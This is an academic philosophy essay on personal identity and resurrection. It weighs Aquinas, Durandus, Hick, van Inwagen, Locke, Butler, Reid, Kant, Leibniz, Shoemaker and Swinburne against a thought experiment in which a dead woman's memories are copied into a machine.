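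Garrigou-Lagrange explains the difference by each soul's essential relation to the particular body it was made to organise, a relation it keeps even when the body is dust. In a passage Stump quotes, Swinburne objects that a soul's past union with a body cannot make it the soul it is now, and that something internal to it must do so. Stump replies that separated souls do differ internally, in what they know, will and remember. This is a fair reply about Socrates and Plato, but it doesn't help with the newborns.

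So far this shows only that a soul can be the same without its memories. The claim that having the memories isn't enough needs a further argument, because something can be sufficient without being necessary. A match, for example, may well be enough to light dry straw, even though lightning could light it too.

In Aquinas's account, sense memories are states of a living body, and another body could have states exactly like them. When the technicians copy what the woman's brain has stored, they transfer information about those states but not the soul that organised her brain.

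The same is true of her intellectual knowledge. A copy might think of a theorem and believe that it had understood it before. On Cory's account, that would be a genuine memory only if the same intellect had understood the theorem earlier. A being could therefore have copies of all the woman's memories but a different soul. Survivalists and corruptionists agree that a being without her soul would not be her, so copying her memories is not enough to make the copy the same person.

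Her soul could not recall the smell of her grandmother's kitchen. The machine with a copy of her memories could describe it in detail, but it might not have her soul. Someone who agrees with John Locke that memory makes the person would probably consider the machine, rather than the soul, to be her.

The argument doesn't establish the impossibility claim, which would require a reason to think that whatever has copied memories must lack the woman's soul. A soul can receive knowledge from outside and remain the same soul, as Dives's does when God gives him knowledge of his brothers after his death. So the fact that the copy's knowledge of her life comes from outside doesn't show that the copy lacks her soul. If her soul were present in a copy for some other reason, the copied memories would not prevent the copy from being her. Whether her soul could be present depends on what sort of matter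 a human soul can organise and what could unite the two, and Aquinas's theory of memory doesn't answer either question.

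## What would make a resurrected human the same human

Aquinas believed that God will restore everyone who has died, each as numerically the same person, even though most of their bodies will have rotted and some will have been eaten by animals or other people. Christian writers were arguing about how to remake a particular human being many centuries before anyone thought of copying a brain.

Aquinas also had a philosophical reason to expect a resurrection, which Van Dyke sets out in *Human Identity, Immanent Causal Relations, and the Principle of Non-Repeatability* (2007). He argued that the soul is by nature the form of a body, so existing without one is contrary to its nature. Nothing contrary to nature lasts for ever, but the soul does, so it must be joined to a body again. Van Dyke doubts the premise that nothing contrary to nature lasts for ever. Even if sound, the argument would show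 only that the soul will have a body again, not that the resulting human being is the one who died.

Aquinas takes up that problem in book IV of his *Summa contra gentiles*. Chapter 80 lists seven objections to the resurrection, and chapter 81 gives his replies.

### Existence that stops and starts

According to the opening objection, nature reproduces kinds of things because it cannot bring back individuals. When an oak dies, another may grow from one of its acorns, but the same oak never comes back, and a man who has rotted away should be no exception. A related objection compares existence to health. If a man falls ill and recovers, his new health is not numerically the same as his old health, because the illness interrupted it. Death likewise interrupts a man's existence, so any later existence would be new and would belong to a new man.

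Aquinas agrees that nature cannot restore the dead. Natural causes work through forms, he says, and a dead thing has lost its form. But God can produce things without natural causes, and his power stays the same when a thing perishes, so he can restore it.

Aquinas answers the comparison with health by denying that death completely interrupts a man's existence. When Dives's body breaks down, his existence stays in his soul, as in Zoll's case for survivalism. At the resurrection, his matter returns to the existence that "persisted in the soul". A dog could not come back this way, because its soul perishes when it dies. This reply is no stronger than Aquinas's argument that the human soul can exist by itself.

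Another objector lists things that seem to vanish at death, including the man's bodily nature, his powers to grow and sense, and his humanity. If something essential to him has ceased to exist, God would have to create a replacement. Aquinas replies that a man has only one substantial form, his rational soul, which makes him a body, an animal and a human being. As long as that soul remains, none of these has lost its form. His powers of growth and sensation do perish with his organs, but Aquinas says losing them doesn't prevent the same man from rising.

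### Hair, nails and cannibals

If God gives a man his own body back, it seems that God should return everything that was ever part of it, including a lifetime of hair and nail clippings and all the flesh that the body has broken down and replaced. The man would then rise enormous. Also, if a man eats only human flesh and fathers children, the same flesh has belonged to his victims, to him and to his children, and it cannot rise in all of them.

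Aquinas answers that a living body replaces its matter all the time. He compares the body to a fire, which stays the same fire while the wood burns up and someone adds more. A boy and the adult he becomes are the same human being, although the adult has much matter that the boy lacked. So God needs to use only enough of a man's old matter to make a body of the proper size. If there isn't enough, perhaps because he died young or lost a limb, God supplies the rest from elsewhere.

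Aquinas holds that flesh eaten by a cannibal returns to the person whose soul first organised it. A cannibal who also ate other food rises with the matter from that food. One who ate only people keeps what he received from his parents, and God supplies the rest. Aquinas also considers a cannibal whose parents were cannibals, and he says that Adam's rib will rise in Eve. The Jesuit Joseph Rickaby, in a note to his translation of the chapter, *Some Points of Reply to Difficulties on the Resurrection*, thought this read like an afternoon chat with "some rather young undergraduates" on the bank of the Seine.

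These answers make it hard to see why a resurrected person needs any of their old matter. If someone can replace all their matter during life and remain the same person, God could presumably resurrect them from entirely new matter. Aquinas could reply that replacement during life is gradual, like changing the wood in a fire that keeps burning. If the fire goes out and someone lights new wood a week later, we would normally call it another fire. Death likewise interrupts the life of the body, so either some of the old matter has to preserve the body's identity until the resurrection, or the soul does this alone.

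### Resurrection or a new body

Aquinas insists on the old matter in the Supplement to the *Summa theologiae*, which his followers compiled from his earlier writings after he died. In the article *Whether in the resurrection the soul will be reunited to the same identical body?*, he argues that a resurrection is a second rising of what has fallen. Only the body fell, so the same body has to rise. If the soul took up a different one, this would be "the assuming of a new body" and not a resurrection.

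Aquinas's opponents include philosophers who thought that souls move from one body to another, so that a robber's soul might pass into a lion. According to Aquinas, they could believe this because they thought a soul was related to its body as a man is to his clothes, which he can change while remaining the same man. But if the soul is the form of the body, the body is part of what the man is.

Aquinas still has to explain how the dust of a corpse could be the same matter as the living body, since it has lost the soul that made it that body. He says that matter is always spread out in space, even before we specify its exact size or shape, which is why one portion can differ from another. This spread-out matter persists while its form changes. So the matter that was in Dives when he died is more properly his than any other matter, whatever it has turned into since.

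Durandus of Saint-Pourçain, a French Dominican who wrote a few decades after Aquinas's death, thought a resurrected person would not need their old matter. He argued that matter by itself is nothing in particular and becomes this or that body only through its form. If Peter's soul organised matter that had once belonged to Paul, the result would be Peter, with Peter's own body. On this view, cannibalism poses no problem for resurrection, because God could raise everyone from new matter and they would all have the same bodies as before.

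Eleonore Stump reads Aquinas in almost this way. In *Resurrection, Reassembly, and Reconstitution*, she argues that God need not gather up anyone's atoms to resurrect them. The soul organises prime matter, matter considered without any form, and prime matter is the same matter if it has the same form. Her reading fits Aquinas's claim that a human being has a single substantial form. It is harder to reconcile with his rules about eaten flesh, which would be pointless if any matter would do. Antonia Fitzpatrick, in *Aquinas on the Unicity of Substantial form and Postmortem Bodily Continuity*, thinks that modern commentators have not fully understood the body's role in his account of human nature.

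A drawback of Durandus's view is that it removes the distinction between resurrection and assuming a new body. Suppose the soul of the woman whose memories the technicians recorded came to organise a body grown from a stranger's cells. By the standard in the Supplement, she would at best have assumed a new body. Durandus would say that she had her own body back, even if her daughter didn't recognise it. On his view, the fact that a copy's matter had never been part of her would not by itself prevent the copy from being her, though whether a human soul could organise something other than flesh is a further question. He would also say that a body made of her own atoms in their old arrangement would not be hers without her soul.

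### Bicycles and hamsters

Van Dyke calls the principle behind the opening objection the principle of non-repeatability. If *A* ceases to exist at a time *t*, and *B* exists at a later time *t*′, then:

*A* ≠ *B*

Christopher Hughes thinks that Aquinas should have rejected this. In Hughes's example, he buys two identical bicycles, takes them apart, and builds two new ones, each with half its parts from one bicycle and half from the other. Then he takes those apart and rebuilds the originals. The bicycles he bought seem to have come back into existence.

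Van Dyke replies that the objection in chapter 80 concerns natural things, and bicycles are artefacts. Aquinas discusses the difference elsewhere, using the example of a statue that someone melts down and recasts. It is the same statue if we mean the metal, but a different one if we mean the shape, because the new shape is a new form. A living thing isn't a lump of some other substance with a shape added, so whether it is the same hamster cannot have two answers. It is also much harder to imagine how a hamster that had died and decomposed could come back than how a bicycle could.

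Van Dyke is probably right about what the objection means, but the principle is hard to test once it applies only to natural things. She considers a vet who revives a hamster a moment after it dies. She thinks Aquinas would say that it is the same hamster, and that the only puzzle is exactly when a soul leaves the body. A defender of the principle can answer any apparent counterexample this way, by saying that the creature had not really died.

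If the principle is true, Aquinas needs to explain why human beings are an exception. Van Dyke thinks his appeal to God's power is too strong if it means that God can bring back anything at all. She prefers an idea from recent metaphysics called immanent causation, which says that a thing lasts only if its later states depend on its earlier states through a process that stays within the thing itself. If God remembered how Dives was and built a man to match, the chain of causes would pass through God's mind, so the man would start a new life instead of continuing the old one.

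In Van Dyke's reconstruction, the soul connects Dives's body at death with his risen body. His body was as it was at death mainly because his soul had organised it, and his risen body will be as it is mainly because the same soul organises it. Between death and resurrection, the soul keeps its ability to organise a body but doesn't use it. God only has to reunite the soul with matter.

This implies that Dives's existence continues while Dives does not exist, which sounds like a contradiction. Van Dyke accepts the description and says it makes sense only because a human soul, unlike any other form of a material thing, can keep the existence of the whole. Survivalists don't face this puzzle, but corruptionists such as Nevitt and Wood, in *Disembodied Souls Without Dualism*, need to explain how the same person can exist before death and after resurrection but not in between.

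Van Dyke's reconstruction also explains why nature could not raise Dives even though his soul survives. Natural causes can work through a form only while it is in matter. Dives's soul is a form that is not in matter, so natural causes cannot work through it, but God can act on it directly.

Her account explains Dives's identity better than it explains the details of his body. A soul that organises human flesh may explain why he has eyes and a heart, but not why he had a scar on his left knee or could recognise his brothers' voices. The scar and the ability to recognise those voices depended on things that had happened to his body. If he rises with them, God has presumably restored them from his own knowledge.

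### Could God manage without the soul?

Most interpreters, including Zoll, think that Aquinas mentions the soul's survival because nobody could return without it. Turner Nevitt disagrees, arguing in *Annihilation, Re-creation, and Intermittent Existence in Aquinas* that only God's power has to continue between death and resurrection.

His evidence is a neglected question from one of Aquinas's quodlibets, public debates in which the audience chose the topics. The question is whether God could reduce something to nothing and then bring back numerically the same thing. Aquinas holds that some things, such as movements, must continue without a break to be one thing, so it would be contradictory for God to restart the same movement after a gap. A stone or a human being does not need unbroken duration. Natural causes still cannot restore it, because they produce things only through movement and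 change, but God does not depend on these, so he could annihilate a human being and then re-create the same one.

Late medieval commentators, including John Capreolus, also read the passage this way, though Adam Wood has defended a different reading. Nevitt (2014), in *Survivalism, Corruptionism, and Intermittent Existence in Aquinas*, admits that Aquinas doesn't mention this possibility when he discusses the resurrection, but thinks his silence is easy to explain. One plausible explanation is that Aquinas believed souls survive, so he didn't need to say what God could do if they perished. The general claim in chapter 81, that God can restore what has perished, also fits Nevitt's reading better than Van Dyke's narrower one.

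One objection to re-creation is that nothing would make the re-created man Dives and not a duplicate. A similar question arises about his first creation, when God made Dives, and not somebody exactly like him, without any earlier Dives to connect him to. If God could do that once, it isn't obvious that he could not do it again. An opponent can reply that the re-created man has to be the same man as someone who existed before, whereas the first Dives did not. Describing the re-created man more fully would not settle the dispute, because a duplicate would fit the same description.

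Nevitt (2025), in *Aquinas on the Necessity of Natures*, argues that for Aquinas even God could not make a human being exist without matter, which is part of the definition of a human being. On this reading, a human being could cease to exist and later exist again, but only with a body.

### A replica and a burnt manuscript

The English philosopher John Hick tried to make sense of resurrection without an immaterial soul, most fully in *Death and Eternal Life* (1976). He tells three stories about a man called John Smith. In the first, Smith vanishes in America, and at the same moment someone exactly like him appears in India, with the same memories, the same fingerprints and even the same contents in his stomach. Hick thinks Smith's friends would be right to accept this man as Smith. In the second, Smith dies in America, where his body remains, and the "replica" appears in India with Smith's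 memories up to his death. In the third, the replica appears in another world populated by people who have died.

Hick imagines that Smith disappears and an exact "replica" of him appears in India. He thinks that once we accept this man as Smith, we should also accept him in a case where Smith dies and leaves a corpse. Hick puts "replica" in quotation marks because an ordinary replica can exist alongside the original, while on his definition there can be only one Smith at a time. But this definition doesn't limit what God could make. If God could create one such man in India, he could create another in Peru, and they could not both be Smith. Hick grants that our idea of personal identity would break down if there were two, but denies that this prevents a single one from being Smith. Yet it would be odd if the man in India were Smith only because God had not made another man in Peru.

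Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, believes that human beings are material things and that they will rise from the dead, but he rejects Hick's kind of re-creation. In a passage that Van Dyke quotes, he imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's own handwriting. They say that heretics burned it in 457 and that God re-created it in 458. Van Inwagen thinks this is impossible even for God, who could make a perfect duplicate but not the manuscript Augustine wrote. Augustine would never have touched the duplicate, because it would not have existed until after his death.

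Collecting a person's old atoms would not ensure that God resurrected the same person. As van Inwagen points out in an encyclopedia article that Stump quotes, atoms in a living thing are replaced so quickly that it has few of the atoms it had a year ago. God could therefore make one person from the atoms that composed Socrates as a boy and another from those that composed him when he died. At most one of them could be Socrates.

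Lynne Rudder Baker, another Christian philosopher who rejected souls, thought the manuscript was a bad analogy. The manuscript has to have been written by Augustine, and God cannot make that true without Augustine. In Baker's view, Smith is the person she is because of her characteristic mental states, including the way she thinks of her body as her own. If God can make a body that supports those states, he can make one that constitutes Smith. People do differ from manuscripts here, since we don't define a person by who made her. But God could presumably make two bodies that support those states, so Baker's answer has the same difficulty as Hick's.

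Van Inwagen suggests that nobody's body is completely destroyed. At the moment of death, God might remove the corpse and leave an imitation for the family to bury or burn. Or he might take only the brain and nervous system, or part of them. He could later revive what he had kept, without any break in the matter that makes up the person.

The usual objection to van Inwagen's account is that it would make God a deceiver on an enormous scale, since every corpse that people mourn or dissect would be a fake. Van Inwagen can reply that he is describing one way a material person could rise, and that God may use another. This is enough if he only wants to show that resurrection is possible. But it gives a believer much less reason to think that resurrection will happen, and a corpse still looks very much like the body of the person who died.

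Dean Zimmerman offers a version in which the corpse is real. Each part of the dying body produces two successors, one that stays in the corpse and one that continues the person's life elsewhere. Van Dyke thinks Aquinas's account has an advantage over both proposals because it doesn't need God to intervene at the moment of death. This is an advantage only to people who already believe in the soul, because a materialist would find an immaterial form at least as extravagant as God taking away a corpse.

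### What a record leaves behind

The technicians' record of the dead woman's memories is closer to Augustine's manuscript than to Aquinas's resurrection. They could describe her in any amount of detail and build a being to match, but the description would not contain her soul. Only information about her would have to continue between her death and the making of the copy. On Van Dyke's reading of Aquinas, that isn't enough even when the information is in God's mind. Aquinas can allow a gap in the woman's existence because her soul continues to exist during it, but no soul connects her to a copy made from information alone.

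Nevitt's reading doesn't help the technicians either. If God can bring back the same woman when nothing of her has survived in between, he does it through a power to create that no natural cause has. Aquinas answers the objection that resurrection is unnatural by saying that it is natural for a soul to have a body, but that only God's power can reunite them. So he would deny that any technique for copying memories could bring her back by itself.

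This supports the insufficiency claim but not the impossibility claim. If the woman remembers the smell of her grandmother's kitchen after the resurrection, God must have put the memory back, since her soul did not retain it. Her memory would be restored and her body remade, yet Aquinas would not doubt that she was the same woman.

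## Locke's prince and cobbler, and memories that change souls

Aquinas relied on the soul to explain how someone who rises from the dead could be the person who died. John Locke, in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, relied on consciousness instead. He says that a risen person could have a body with a different make and different parts and still be the same person, if the same consciousness came with the soul that lived in it. He imagines a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body just after the cobbler's own soul has left, and bringing with it the prince's awareness of his earlier life. Locke thinks it is obvious that the result would be the same person as the prince, answerable only for what the prince did, even though everyone except the prince himself would take him for the cobbler.

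Locke explains this by distinguishing a man from a person. A man is a living animal of a certain shape, and stays the same as long as the same life continues in his body. A person is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. It is the same person as far back as it is conscious of its past thoughts and actions, which for most purposes means as far back as it remembers them. So the being who wakes up in the cobbler's shop is the same man as the cobbler but the same person as the prince.

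In Locke's version of this case, the prince's soul moves into the cobbler's body along with his memories. Philosophers often use the case to argue that a person goes wherever her memories go, but a substance dualist can agree about who the person is and say that the soul explains it. A dualist could also say that the machine loaded with the dead woman's memories would be her if her soul arrived with them. To find out whether the soul or the memory makes someone the same person, Locke needs cases in which one moves without the other.

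### Nestor's soul without Nestor's memories

Locke imagines a man of his own day who has the soul that once belonged to Nestor or Thersites, two of the Greeks at Troy in the *Iliad*, but who remembers nothing that either of them did. Locke thinks this man could not regard their actions as his own, or care about them more than about anyone else's. In his view, having Nestor's soul would no more make the man Nestor than having a few particles from Nestor's body would. But if the man found himself conscious of any of Nestor's actions, he would be the same person as Nestor.

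Locke once met a man who was convinced that his soul had been Socrates's. The man held an important post and was considered very rational.

Locke also imagines a soul that has one set of memories by day and another by night, and never has both at once. He says that this one soul would make two persons, a day-man and a night-man.

A dualist can reply that Locke's contemporary was Nestor and has simply forgotten. A woman who loses her memory in a car crash may be unable to think of her wedding as something she did, but it was still her wedding. Locke would say that we are thinking of the same human being and assuming that this is also the same person. But we have a reason apart from memory to say that she was the bride, since she has the bride's body. Only a soul connects Locke's contemporary with Nestor, and nobody could ever discover that it did. This makes the dualist's reply hard to believe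 but doesn't refute it.

### One consciousness in two souls

Locke is more tentative about whether one person could have two souls in succession. When someone remembers doing something, the remembering is a new act that represents an old one. We sometimes dream of doing things we never did, and believe the dream while it lasts. So Locke sees no way to prove that a soul could not seem to remember doing something that another soul did. If consciousness can pass between souls, he concludes, "two thinking substances may make but one person". He also challenges dualists to show why a person could not stay the same while her immaterial substance changes, since an animal stays the same while its matter changes.

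If Locke is right about both cases, having the same soul is neither sufficient nor necessary for being the same person. A man could have Nestor's soul without being Nestor, and the same consciousness could continue in a different soul. Locke still thought it more probable that each person's consciousness belongs to a single immaterial substance. He also thought that matter might be able to think, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to John Locke* explains that he found this no more puzzling than an immaterial soul feeling pain when something moves in the body.

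Locke trusts God, in his goodness, not to let consciousness pass between souls where happiness or misery is at stake, so that no creature is punished through a "fatal error" for what another did. But on Locke's own theory it is hard to see what the error would be. If the same consciousness makes the same person, a soul that receives the consciousness of a murder is the same person as the murderer, and punishing it would be just. Locke's worry makes sense only if the soul that receives the memory didn't commit the murder, as a soul theorist would say.

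### Butler and the men who remember Waterloo

The English clergyman Joseph Butler argued in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736) that Locke had the relation between memory and identity backwards. Butler thought it obvious that being conscious of one's own identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute" that identity, just as knowledge presupposes truth and cannot create it. Michael Ayers notes that the German philosopher Leibniz had made much the same point earlier, though less elegantly.

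The University of Notre Dame's *The self, part II* gives the example of the many men who think they are Napoleon and claim to remember losing the battle of Waterloo. They may be sincere, but they only seem to remember it. Only a real memory could make someone the same person as Napoleon, and the obvious difference between real and apparent memories is that a real memory is of something that happened to the person who has it. But then we have to know whether a man is Napoleon before we can say whether he remembers losing at Waterloo, so we can't use memory to define personal identity.

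Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, replies with a broader concept, quasi-memory. When I remember an event, my present state of mind corresponds to my own past experience of it and exists because of that experience. When I quasi-remember an event, the experience can have been anyone's. All remembering is therefore quasi-remembering, but a person could in principle quasi-remember what happened to someone else. Shoemaker imagines that we stored memories chemically in our blood, so that after a transfusion a patient might recall, "from the inside", a few things that the donor did. The patient would not be the donor, since most of what he recalled would still come from his own life.

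Shoemaker can then define personal identity without assuming it:

1. Two total states of mind at different times are directly connected if the later one contains a quasi-memory that an experience in the earlier one caused in the right way.
2. They are connected if they are directly connected or if a series of direct connections joins them.
3. Connected states belong to the same person, provided that the chain of causes between them has not branched.

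Neither of the first two steps relies on the idea of being the same person, so the definition isn't circular. But Shoemaker doesn't give a general account of which causes work "in the right way". Suppose I have forgotten an event but know about it because you told me, and you knew only because I had once told you. My knowledge ultimately comes from my own experience, yet I don't remember the event. The technicians' record might preserve the woman's memories, or it might be more like a very long conversation in which someone tells the machine about her life.

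Philosophers still disagree about whether quasi-memory escapes Butler's objection. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) defends quasi-memory theories against John McDowell, who thinks they don't escape it. The defence draws on a feature of memory that Shoemaker had described. If I accurately remember shouting at a meeting, I can't be wrong only about whether I was the one who shouted. If I merely quasi-remember the shouting, I can be wrong about that, because someone else may have shouted.

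*Further thoughts on memory* cites the case of a real patient, R.B., a 48-year-old man who seriously injured his head in a car accident. Soon afterwards he could remember events from his past, but they didn't feel like his own. His case suggests that remembering an experience doesn't require a sense that it was one's own. It is weaker evidence that anyone could remember another person's life, because the life R.B. remembered was his.

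I think Shoemaker's reply answers the charge of circularity. But it doesn't show that memory is what makes someone the same person, because a dualist can use the concept of quasi-memory too. The dualist can agree that the machine quasi-remembers the dead woman's wedding and still ask whether it has her soul.

Butler thought that a person must keep the same soul, or at least the same substance, to remain the same person. If a man swears that the same tree has stood in one place for fifty years, he means that it is the same for the purposes of property and ordinary life. Butler thinks it isn't strictly the same tree if none of its original matter is left. He says that persons are the same in the strict sense, so they can't change their substance. He also points out that Locke defines a person as a thinking *being*, and argues that a being is a substance. Locke could reply that an oak or a horse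 is also a being, and that it lasts while its matter is replaced. Butler would say they stay the same only in the loose sense, but he gives little reason, apart from finding it obvious, to think that our identity must be stricter.

### The officer who forgot the orchard

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid found a different fault in Locke's theory in *Memory*, one of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). In his example, a schoolmaster beats a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be an officer, captures an enemy flag in his first campaign, and much later becomes a general. When he captures the flag, he remembers the beating. By the time he is a general, he remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the beating.

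If a person is whoever he remembers being, and nobody else, it follows that:

- the general = the young officer, because he remembers capturing the flag;
- the young officer = the boy, because he remembers the beating;
- the general ≠ the boy, because he doesn't remember the beating.

These can't all be true. Identity is transitive, so if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. Remembering isn't transitive, because the general can remember being the officer, and the officer can remember being the boy, even if the general can't remember being the boy. So being the same person can't consist simply in remembering.

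Locke's defenders can repair the theory by using chains of memories. On this version, the general is the boy because he remembers being someone who remembered being the boy. *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* describes this as identity through overlapping strands of memory links. More generally, a later person *p*ₙ is the same as an earlier person *p*₀ if there is a series

*p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ

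in which each remembers some of the experiences of the one before. Jonathan Bennett, who edited Reid's essay for modern readers, thinks that Reid was uncharitable, because Locke could have taken it for granted that identity is transitive and let the links add up. Modern psychological-continuity theories have a similar structure, with intentions and traits among the links.

The repair creates a problem for Locke, who wanted memory to determine what a person is responsible for. He thought it reasonable that on Judgement Day nobody would have to answer "for what he knows nothing of". If a chain of memories is enough for identity, the general is the person who robbed the orchard, even though he can never recall it. Locke would have to say that the general is not answerable for something he did, or give up his view of Judgement Day.

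No chain of memories connects Nestor to Locke's contemporary, however, so a Lockean can still say that the two are different persons with the same soul. Reid's problem doesn't arise for soul theorists, because having the same soul is transitive. If the general has the officer's soul and the officer has the boy's, then the general has the boy's soul, whatever he has forgotten.

### Kant's elastic balls

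In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant imagines a row of thinking substances that pass on their states as elastic balls pass on motion. When one ball hits another of the same kind in a straight line, the first stops and the second moves off with all of its motion. Similarly, the first substance passes its thoughts, together with its consciousness of them, to the second, which passes these and its own to the third, and so on. The last substance would be conscious of everything the others had thought and felt, and would take it all to be its own past.

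Locke could call this a single person who has moved from one substance to the next. Kant says it would not have been "one and the same person" throughout. He was arguing against philosophers who thought that self-consciousness proves that the soul is a lasting thing. The word "I" goes with all my thoughts and seems to stand for the same thing whenever I use it. But it would seem that way to the last substance in Kant's row too, so this can't prove that one substance has been there all along.

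The example raises a worry for anyone who thinks that the soul makes the person. Suppose that every night, while a woman sleeps, her soul ceases to exist and is replaced by a new one with the same memories and habits. She wakes up, recognises her husband and goes to work, and neither of them notices anything. According to substance dualism, a different person gets up every morning. She isn't the woman her husband married, and she never made the promises that she remembers making. It is hard to see how anyone could know that this isn't happening.

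Animalists, like dualists, have to admit that a person could be replaced without anyone noticing. Someone could in principle exchange the woman's body every night for a perfect duplicate, and an animalist would have to say that the original woman was gone. But her husband could discover the exchange by staying awake, whereas he could never see a change of souls. This is a disadvantage for dualism, because we judge who people are all the time without ever checking their souls.

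### Memory as evidence

Butler had already considered the suggestion that a new self replaces the old one every day. He says nobody in his wits would neglect his health or affairs because he suspected that someone else would be living his life tomorrow. If someone asks whether memory might deceive us about this, he replies that the same question arises after any proof, because following a proof also depends on memory.

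Reid thinks memory is evidence of who we are but doesn't make us who we are. His memory of talking to a Dr Stewart twenty years earlier is evidence that he existed then, but it isn't what makes that true. He also knows who gave birth to him, though he can't remember being born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* says that memory provides "first-personal evidence" of identity without being its ground. Reid thinks Locke confused the evidence for a fact with the fact itself, as if believing that the world was created could make it true that it was.

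Evidence doesn't have to rule out every possible error. A shopkeeper can know that a banknote is genuine even though a perfect forgery is possible. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that we can't know who people are if it is merely possible that souls change.

It is a weaker reply if the question is whether memory gives us any reason to prefer one lasting soul to a series of souls. Let *M* be the fact that the woman wakes up seeming to remember yesterday. Let *S* be the hypothesis that she has the same soul as yesterday, and *R* the hypothesis that a new soul has received everything from the old one. By Bayes's theorem:

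P(*S* | *M*) / P(*R* | *M*) = [P(*M* | *S*) / P(*M* | *R*)] × [P(*S*) / P(*R*)]

She would have the same apparent memories on either hypothesis, so P(*M* | *S*) and P(*M* | *R*) are equal and the first fraction on the right is 1. Her memories therefore do not change the odds. They are evidence that she has the same soul only against a different alternative, such as her having a new soul without the old soul's memories.

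Butler has an argument that would give the dualist more. He says that a person must be either a substance or a property of one, and that a property can't move from one substance to another. So if I am conscious of being the same person, I am conscious of being the same substance. This argument fails because, as Kant's row of balls shows, even if a state can't move to another substance, the next substance could have one exactly like it and be just as convinced that it had been there all along.

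The dualist can still say that *R* was improbable to begin with. A woman who lived to eighty would need more than 29,000 souls, each replaced overnight without a trace, and it is much simpler to suppose that she has one. We reason similarly when we leave a chair in an empty room and assume it is the same chair when we come back. This seems to me a good reason for someone who already believes in souls to reject the nightly replacements. But a materialist who values simplicity will point out that it is simpler still to suppose there are no souls.

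The machine differs from the woman who wakes up in her own bed because we know how it got its apparent memories, and it would have them whether or not the dead woman's soul had come with them. Similarly, if a witness has memorized a statement that somebody else wrote, his fluency is no reason to think he was at the scene of the crime. A dualist can therefore trust her own memories without trusting the machine's. But since the machine would have the same memories either way, they aren't evidence that the soul is missing either. To conclude that it is missing, she needs some account of where a soul can be and what brings it there.

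### The king of China

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argues in *Discourse on metaphysics* (1686) that the survival of the soul would not be worth having without memories. He imagines a man who could become king of China on condition that he forgets everything he has been, as if he were born anew. Leibniz thinks that in practice this would be the same as destroying the man and creating a king of China in his place, so the man would have no reason to want it.

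Leibniz held that no substance perishes, and he doesn't say that the man would really cease to exist. He also held that the souls of animals, if they have them, last as ours do. But he thought the immortality promised by religion had to include memory, since otherwise there would be "nothing desirable about it" and nobody could deserve reward or punishment. He believed God preserves both our substance and our "person", by which he meant our memory and knowledge of what we are.

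A substance dualist who thinks that the person goes wherever the soul goes will use the word "person" differently and say that the man becomes the king, no matter what he forgets. She can still agree with Leibniz that the man would gain little by it, because whether he is the king is a separate question from whether being the king would give him what he wants.

Leibniz's example may also make memory look more important than it is, because he offers the man something good. Suppose instead that the man will be tortured after he becomes king. Bernard Williams argued that a person can reasonably fear pain even if he will have lost all his memories before it begins. Much of what we look forward to, such as seeing our children again or finishing a piece of work, depends on remembering our lives, but pain is bad for us whether or not we remember anything. If the man is right to dread the torture,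 he has some concern for his future that doesn't depend on memory.

Shoemaker thinks there can also be concern without identity. He imagines people who split in two like amoebas, and says that such a person could care about the two resulting people just as we care about our own futures, even though she would not be numerically identical to both.

On Aquinas's account, the dead woman's soul would be only a little better off than the king of China, since it would keep her knowledge but lose her sense memories. If she had cared most about those memories, she might have been glad that the machine would have copies of them, even if she didn't believe it would be her.

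## Swinburne's divided brain and the soul that cannot be split

A dualist who thinks the machine has the dead woman's memories but not her soul needs a reason to believe in souls. Richard Swinburne bases one of his reasons on an imaginary operation that leaves two people remembering the same life.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing one of the brain's two hemispheres. In an article for Oxford University Press's blog, Swinburne points out that whichever hemisphere they remove, the patient keeps most of her memories and much the same character. He then imagines three people, Alexandra, Alex and Sandra. A surgeon removes both hemispheres from each of them, then connects Alexandra's left hemisphere to what remains of Alex's brain and her right hemisphere to what remains of Sandra's. Two people wake up, and each remembers Alexandra's childhood and says that she is Alexandra.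 They can't both be right, because two people can't be the same person.

Nobody has performed this operation, and the philosopher John Schwenkler doubts that anyone could survive it. In *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Swinburne (2021) says he thinks it is physically possible, but that his argument only needs the story to be free of contradiction.

Each patient has received part of Alexandra's brain as well as her memories, so neither is a copy. But if having half her brain doesn't settle whether a patient is Alexandra, having only her memories is unlikely to settle it either.

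Swinburne's argument, applied to the patient in Alex's body, goes like this:

1. Suppose we know everything that anyone could discover about this patient's body, brain, memories and character.
2. All of it is consistent with her being Alexandra, and all of it is consistent with her not being Alexandra.
3. So if she is Alexandra, something that we can't observe makes her Alexandra.
4. It can't be a material part of her, because we already know about all her material parts.
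5. So it must be an immaterial part, which is a soul.

Swinburne concludes that Alexandra goes where her soul goes, and that nobody can know where it has gone after an operation like this.

Steps 1 to 3 lead to the further-fact view, according to which the facts about bodies, brains and mental states don't settle who is who. Let *D* be a complete description of those facts, *a* Alexandra, and *b* the patient in Alex's body. Swinburne claims:

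◇(*D* and *b* = *a*) and ◇(*D* and *b* ≠ *a*)

Swinburne then argues for a soul from the principle that the same parts, existing for the same period with the same properties and in the same arrangement, can't make up a different thing. So if the patient could be Alexandra or somebody else without any difference in her matter, the two outcomes must differ in an immaterial part.

Someone could accept the further fact but reject this principle. Lynne Rudder Baker did not believe in souls, but she said that she too held a "simple view" of personal identity, on which being the same person can't be analysed into anything else. Baker thought that a person lasts as long as their first-person perspective does, and that this perspective isn't an extra part of them.

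Swinburne also needs the soul to be indivisible, since otherwise half of it might go to each patient. He points out that when someone sees one thing and hears another at the same moment, the same person is aware of both, rather than one part of her seeing and another part hearing. He infers that experiences belong to the whole person and never to her parts.

Some patients who have had surgery for epilepsy make this less obvious. Their surgeons cut the nerve fibres that join the two hemispheres. If an experimenter then flashes the word "spoon" on the left side of such a patient's view, the information reaches only the right hemisphere. Some patients say they saw nothing, but pick out a spoon with the left hand. Swinburne could say that the patient has one soul and that the word never reached her consciousness. But we normally take behaviour like choosing the right object as a sign of awareness.

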